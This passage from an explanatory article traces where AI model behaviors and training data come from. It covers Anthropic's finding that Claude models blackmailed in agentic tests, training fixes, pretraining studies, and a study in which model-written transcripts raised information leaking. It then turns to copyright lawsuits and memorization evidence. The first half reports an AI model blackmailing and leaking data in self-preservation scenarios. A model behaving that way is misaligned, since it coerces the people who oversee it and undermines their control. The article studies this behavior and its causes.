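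The researchers also checked whether post-training had accidentally encouraged the misbehavior. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, describes a scaled-down run of the company's post-training on a smaller model. Misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off, whereas accidental encouragement should have increased it. Further reinforcement learning also reduced misbehavior. But the scaled-down run focused on alignment data, and the reinforcement learning used exercises meant to prevent harm, so these results are better evidence against accidental encouragement in safety training than against misbehavior carrying over from training in other abilities.

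Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of additional training. The first three rows below show average misbehavior across three tests with Claude Sonnet 4, and the last shows blackmail alone in a separate experiment.

| Added training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the AI also explains its values | 22% | About 3% |
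| Three million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, with stories about admirable AIs | 65% | 19% |

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Those models had many changes to their training, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the stories. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had also trained on scenarios much like the test.

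#### Whether science fiction was the origin

The experiments show that adding stories and documents to training can reduce blackmail, but not where the behavior came from. The technical post says that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories", though none of its experiments removed science fiction from pretraining.

Training on advice about users' ethical dilemmas reduced misbehavior too, as did adding unneeded tools to the training exercises. Because a remedy can work whatever the cause, neither result identifies the text that taught the model to blackmail. Even if the model learned the behavior in pretraining, the source could have been news reports about dangerous AI, essays by safety researchers, or thrillers in which people blackmail each other. Kutasov and colleagues also say they are uncertain what makes the stories work.

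In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the origin by removing text from the training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, then gave them scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful option. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful option 45% of the time (random guessing would give 50%). For a second model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters. That model chose the harmful option 31% of the time.

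Adding invented documents about badly behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, raised the rate from 45% to 51%. Adding the same amount of text about well-behaved AIs instead lowered it to 9%.

This is good evidence that writing about AI influences how small models answer such questions. It doesn't isolate the effect of science fiction, because the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and removed news, research and fiction together. In a separate comparison, stories about kind AIs were much less effective than documents resembling articles, possibly because so much of their text was plot and scenery or because they were less like the test questions.

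The results also don't apply directly to Claude. Tice and colleagues tested choices between two written options, whereas Anthropic's agents had to devise and send a threat. The researchers also trained each model only once. Post-training complicated the pattern, because after identical post-training, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs chose the harmful option less often than the one trained on ordinary web text.

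#### How the press reported it

Much of the press coverage presented a probable origin as an established one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic had "traced" the behavior to science fiction. The article lists Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL 9000 as examples, although Anthropic's experiments didn't test the effect of either. It also says that the AIs in Anthropic's new stories faced the same kinds of scenarios as in the tests, which the technical post contradicts. It questions whether the explanation is complete only after more than half of the article.

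Anthropic's own publicity contributed to this. In *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, Leistner quotes the company's post on X, which said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The X post omits the technical post's "most likely" but still presents the claim as a belief. Its description also covers far more than science fiction and could include a newspaper article about AI risk.

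Other coverage was more careful. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) makes a strong claim in its headline but quotes the "most likely" wording in its second paragraph. Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* says the company "claims to have found an explanation". The technical post is the better source for tracing a behavior because readers can compare the claim with the experiments.

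### Rewards and model-written data as sources

The two investigations show why searching a public corpus can fail to explain a chatbot's habit. A search for "goblin" would return a huge number of pages, but the reward that made the word common in the chatbot's answers is a scoring rule, which no text collection contains. The example answers that helped spread the word are text, but OpenAI keeps them private. A sudden change between versions, especially one tied to a particular style or setting, is a reason to consider post-training before looking for a source page.

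Reading model-written examples may not reveal their effect either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on model-written transcripts of an AI using tools. In a test from the same family as Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the training raised the model's rate of leaking information from 4.6% to about 24%. Filtering the harmful actions out of the transcripts made no meaningful difference, so someone searching the filtered transcripts for examples of leaking could easily have missed the cause. The result shows that post-training can produce this kind of misbehavior, though not that it did so in Claude 4.

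OpenAI identified a reward and a set of examples that probably strengthened its effect, while Anthropic identified a gap in safety training and a broad category of text that might have filled it. Neither company traced its model's behavior to a particular document. Both had full access to their models and data, but that access doesn't automatically show which training examples mattered.

Nautiyal (2026) tested this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* with a habit whose cause was known. After a short warm-up, reinforcement learning rewarded a small model for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing random answers had no effect. The rewarded answers were therefore a cause of the habit, and a good attribution method should have found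 them.

The methods, which resemble influence functions, mostly found the steps at which the model had learned anything. Ranking steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to "QZXBT", worked about as well. Within the steps where the model learned, no method did much better than chance at picking out the rewarded answers. When Nautiyal scored individual answers, the results changed between training runs, and even between fresh sets of answers from the same model.

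One signal did appear in all three runs, when Nautiyal looked at the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens instead of the whole answer. Scoring single words may therefore be a better way to trace a verbal tic. But the cause in this experiment was deliberately concentrated in a few early answers. Nautiyal cites other research in which a model's tendency to flatter users came from examples spread throughout the training data, so filtering them out would have meant discarding much of it.

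## Checking outside claims against disclosures and court records

Lawsuits can force developers to hand over records they would not otherwise publish, including what they downloaded for training and what their chatbots wrote to users. Outsiders can use these records to check some of what they had already inferred. Most of the records come from copyright cases, where each side picks the figures that help it and the public versions leave out a great deal. A company's statement about its own training data is stronger evidence when it hurts the company's case than when it helps.

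### The books behind GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two book collections, Books1 and Books2, and gave their sizes but not their contents. In 2023, the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI, and their complaint tried to identify both collections by size. They estimated that Books2 held about 294,000 titles and argued that only pirate libraries such as Library Genesis (LibGen) offered that many. They estimated that Books1 held about 63,000 titles, close to the size of Project Gutenberg, and concluded that it came from there.

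Three years later, in a case brought by a larger group of authors, OpenAI (2026) stated that it had trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on compilations of books from LibGen. The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's staff called the two collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" and renamed them for the paper. If so, Tremblay and Awad were right about Books2 but wrong about Books1. Size can rule out a source that is too small, but a match in size is weak evidence because unrelated collections can easily be about the same size.

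### Searching Books3 and LibGen

In 2023, Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* identified most of the titles in Books3 and published a searchable list. Meta had already named Books3 as training data in its paper on the first LLaMA model, so a book's appearance on the list was good evidence that this model had been trained on it.

A search of LibGen is less conclusive. Court documents from *Kadrey v. Meta* showed in early 2025 that Meta had downloaded books from LibGen, and Reisner then published a search tool for LibGen's catalog. But the catalog keeps growing, and it doesn't record which files any one company took.

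A record that a company downloaded a book doesn't prove that its model trained on it. In June 2025, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* found that Anthropic had downloaded Books3, at least five million files from LibGen, and at least two million from another pirate library. The company had trained its models on only some of these books and kept the rest in a general library. If an author finds her novel in LibGen's catalog, Anthropic may have had a copy, which is a good reason to investigate further. Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over the pirated copies, but a payment from it isn't evidence that Claude trained on a particular book.

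### Two claims about GPT-4o

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, claimed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on paywalled books. They used DE-COP, the quiz that asks a model to pick a real passage from among paraphrases, on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, the company that one of them founded. O'Reilly shows part of each book free online and sells access to the rest. The test compared books published before the model's training cutoff with later ones:

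| Model | AUC on paywalled passages | AUC on free passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Comparing older books with newer ones creates the date problem that undermined WikiMIA. As a check, GPT-4o mini, which has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, was also tested and scored close to chance. This makes dates a less likely explanation for GPT-4o's result, but a more capable model might also be better at using clues about dates. The gap between GPT-4o's scores on free and paywalled passages is harder to explain by dates, because both kinds of passage come from the same books. They may differ in other ways, since introductions and sample chapters are often easier to paraphrase than technical material.

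The study suggested LibGen as a possible route, since all the tested books were available there. OpenAI now says that, apart from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, none of the models in the authors' lawsuit, which include GPT-4o, trained on material downloaded from LibGen. This denial leaves the study's main claim open. The authors' brief also describes downloads from other places, including a second pirate source whose name is missing from the public version. The books in the lawsuit are ordinary trade books, mostly fiction, so the case may never reveal anything about O'Reilly's books.

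The denial also makes it uncertain where GPT-4o got the long passages from novels that it reproduced in the fine-tuning experiments. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues thought that some of the models they tested had trained on complete pirated copies. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, GPT-4o didn't get the text from a LibGen download. OpenAI says it trained its later models on Common Crawl and other public websites, and that those sites contain at least parts of some or all of the authors' books. This fits the researchers' second search, which found most of the long passages on the web in slightly altered form.

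### The *New York Times*'s verbatim examples

Exhibit J of the *Times*'s 2023 complaint contains examples of GPT-4 reproducing the newspaper's articles. OpenAI objected that the *Times* had used "deceptive prompts" and fed parts of the articles to the chatbot, The Verge reported. In March 2026, OpenAI was still asking for the prompts and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

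Extraction tests normally involve giving the model the start of a text, so OpenAI's objection is stronger against a claim about ordinary use than against a claim about memorization. But without the prompts, nobody can check how much of each article the model received.

Later records support the claim that OpenAI trained on the publishers' articles. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its training text, from Common Crawl and datasets it built itself, included news articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the *Times* and four other groups of publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts contend that 6.3 million of those works were used in training.

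Even with access to the data, the experts had to decide what counts as a match. The *Times* and the publishers of the *Daily News* seek a ruling only on articles that share a run of 16 words with OpenAI's copy and have at least 80% of their three-word sequences in it.

The 6.3 million figure also lets auditors estimate how likely a text is to be in the training data before they run a membership test, which they usually can't do. For these publishers, the estimate is about 58%. At that starting probability, a test that catches 2% of training texts at a 1% false-positive rate would be right about 73% of the time when it flags a text, compared with 18% if only a tenth of the texts were in the training data. The estimate applies to the OpenAI models in this case, and the share for a small local paper could be very different.

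OpenAI's own safeguards support the claim that its models memorized text. The company says it ran internal tests to find text sequences that its models were more likely to reproduce, then added those sequences to a filter that checks the chatbot's output. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), the publishers say that OpenAI also searched its training data for their articles and kept a list of those its models were likely to reproduce. Together with Exhibit J, this is strong evidence that the models memorized some *Times* text, though the two sides still disagree about how much.

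### How often ordinary chats reproduce text

OpenAI says its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions. The company first gave this figure in September 2026 and repeated it in an October 23 brief, which PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes. It also reports these results, including some from the other side's experts:

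| Searched for | Who searched | Result | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publishers' articles | OpenAI's expert | 24 in 20 million | 0.00012% |
| Articles from the *Times* and the *Daily News* group | Those publishers' experts | Rate only | 0.00011% |
| Articles from Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET and PCMag | Ziff Davis's experts | Rate only | 0.00002% |
| The authors' books | OpenAI's expert | 14 in 20 million | 0.00007% |
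| The authors' books | The authors' side | 31 in 108 million | 0.00003% |

The longest reproduction from a news article had 43 words, and 12 of the 14 from books had 32 words or fewer. Many would be too short to pass the test that researchers used on ChatGPT in 2023, which required a match of roughly 38 words.

#### The publishers' answer

The publishers' main objection, filed before OpenAI announced the 24 matches, is that the sample isn't representative. They say OpenAI deleted more than a million of the conversations selected for it and substituted others, then replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at about 10% of the sample. They also say the remaining redactions hide the publishers' names and web addresses, which makes searching harder. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all.

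According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample leaves out temporary chats, chats that users deleted, and business customers' chats. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports news organizations' argument that people trying to get around paywalls were the most likely to delete their chats.

The substitutions alone probably don't explain the low rate. Even if the missing 10% had contained reproductions 100 times as often as the rest, the search would have found about 260 instead of 24, or 0.0013% of conversations. The publishers also say that the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT searched the web, but text copied from a fetched page isn't evidence of memorization. The deleted and temporary chats are a more serious gap, because there may be far more of them and nobody can now measure how often they contained reproductions.

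The output filter probably isn't the main explanation either. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs and the 20 million add up to the 108 million that the authors' side reviewed, so its search, which found only 31 reproductions, probably included them.

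#### Why a low rate is compatible with extensive memorization

The rate in ordinary chats depends on what people ask as well as on what the model has memorized:

share of chats with a reproduction = share that prompt for a memorized passage × chance that the model continues it × chance that the safeguards let it through

Suppose users enter the opening of a memorized passage in one chat in 50,000. If the model would continue half of these passages correctly and its safeguards block 90% of those continuations, one chat in a million contains a reproduction. A model that could continue only 5% of the passages but had no safeguards would produce the same rate. An outsider with only the chat logs couldn't tell the two models apart, although the first is ten times as likely to continue a passage.

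OpenAI's own experiments show that how much text the models reproduce depends on the prompts. Its expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, and more than 68,000 replies contained no reproductions. When he deliberately tried to extract 19 articles with about 9,400 prompts, the models reproduced an average of 2.3% of the articles' content.

The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts, some to models that OpenAI has never released. OpenAI says they extracted part of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works. The *Times* alone is suing over about six million articles. If the experts extracted parts of 2.6% of them, that would be more than 150,000 articles. But 4.4% of a 1,000-word article is only 44 words, so many of the matches may be weak evidence of memorization.

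The authors' expert got a much longer result, a continuous passage of 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that extracting it took more than 5.3 million prompts and that the passage is only 0.62% of the book. Those facts are relevant to whether ChatGPT competes with the novel, but they don't make it plausible that the model produced 1,899 matching words by chance. Ahmed and colleagues had recovered nothing from the same novel when they tested GPT-4.1, which isn't one of the models in the lawsuit. The expert's success therefore also shows how little can be concluded from a failed attempt.

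As of November 2, 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Extraction as evidence in court

In the United States, reproduced passages have so far mainly helped plaintiffs avoid dismissal. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let much of the *Times*'s case continue. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes him as saying that the newspaper's examples supported a "plausible inference" of infringement by users. That standard is easy to meet, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

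The authors' claim about outputs also survived, but it rested on different evidence. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that the authors complained of accurate summaries of their books and of outlines for sequels. A summary may infringe copyright, but it is weak evidence of training on the book itself.

Failed extraction helped the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The judge, who ruled for Meta, noted that even prompts designed to extract text got no more than about 50 words from any plaintiff's book. Cooper and colleagues' results for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* are consistent with that finding, but their results for *Harry Potter* show that it doesn't hold for every author.

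#### Whether the model contains a copy

A separate legal question is whether a model that has memorized a text is itself a copy of that text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two European rulings from November 2025 that reached opposite conclusions. In a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics it had output in response to simple prompts. OpenAI could appeal this first-instance ruling. In London, the High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs.

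The two cases may conflict less than they seem to, because they involved different kinds of models and different laws. US courts haven't yet decided the question, according to Lemley and Cooper. Weights don't store text the way a database does, and existing law gives little guidance on something that only might produce a copy. Under current law, Lemley and Cooper expect courts to look at what a model can do and to find that it contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They find this outcome unsatisfying and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has previously represented defendants in AI copyright cases, including Meta and Anthropic.

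On this view, a model could contain a copy of one book it trained on but not of another. *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B would clearly count as a copy. A passage that the model outputs once in thousands of attempts probably wouldn't, even though researchers could reasonably say the model had memorized it. A ruling that a model contains no copy of a text would therefore not show that the text was absent from its training data.

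### What disclosure laws reveal

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used, describe their other sources, and list the web domains that supplied the most text. Large developers have to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, and small ones the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

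A domain listed in the developer's summary is good evidence that the developer collected text from that website, but it doesn't show which pages. The developer may also have collected text from unlisted websites, because it can leave out up to 90% of the domains. If the summary names a public dataset, an investigator can search that dataset for the text, though the developer may have filtered the dataset before training.

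Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has published a summary of the training data for its own small model, SmolLM3. The company trained the model on public datasets, so an investigator can use the summary to find the text and search it. An investigator couldn't do this with a summary that described a private collection only as "licensed books".

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires even less detail about individual sources. Developers have to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, when they collected it, and whether any of it is copyrighted or licensed. They don't have to list domains, titles or web addresses, so a novelist could learn from the summary that a company had trained on copyrighted books, but not whether hers was one of them.
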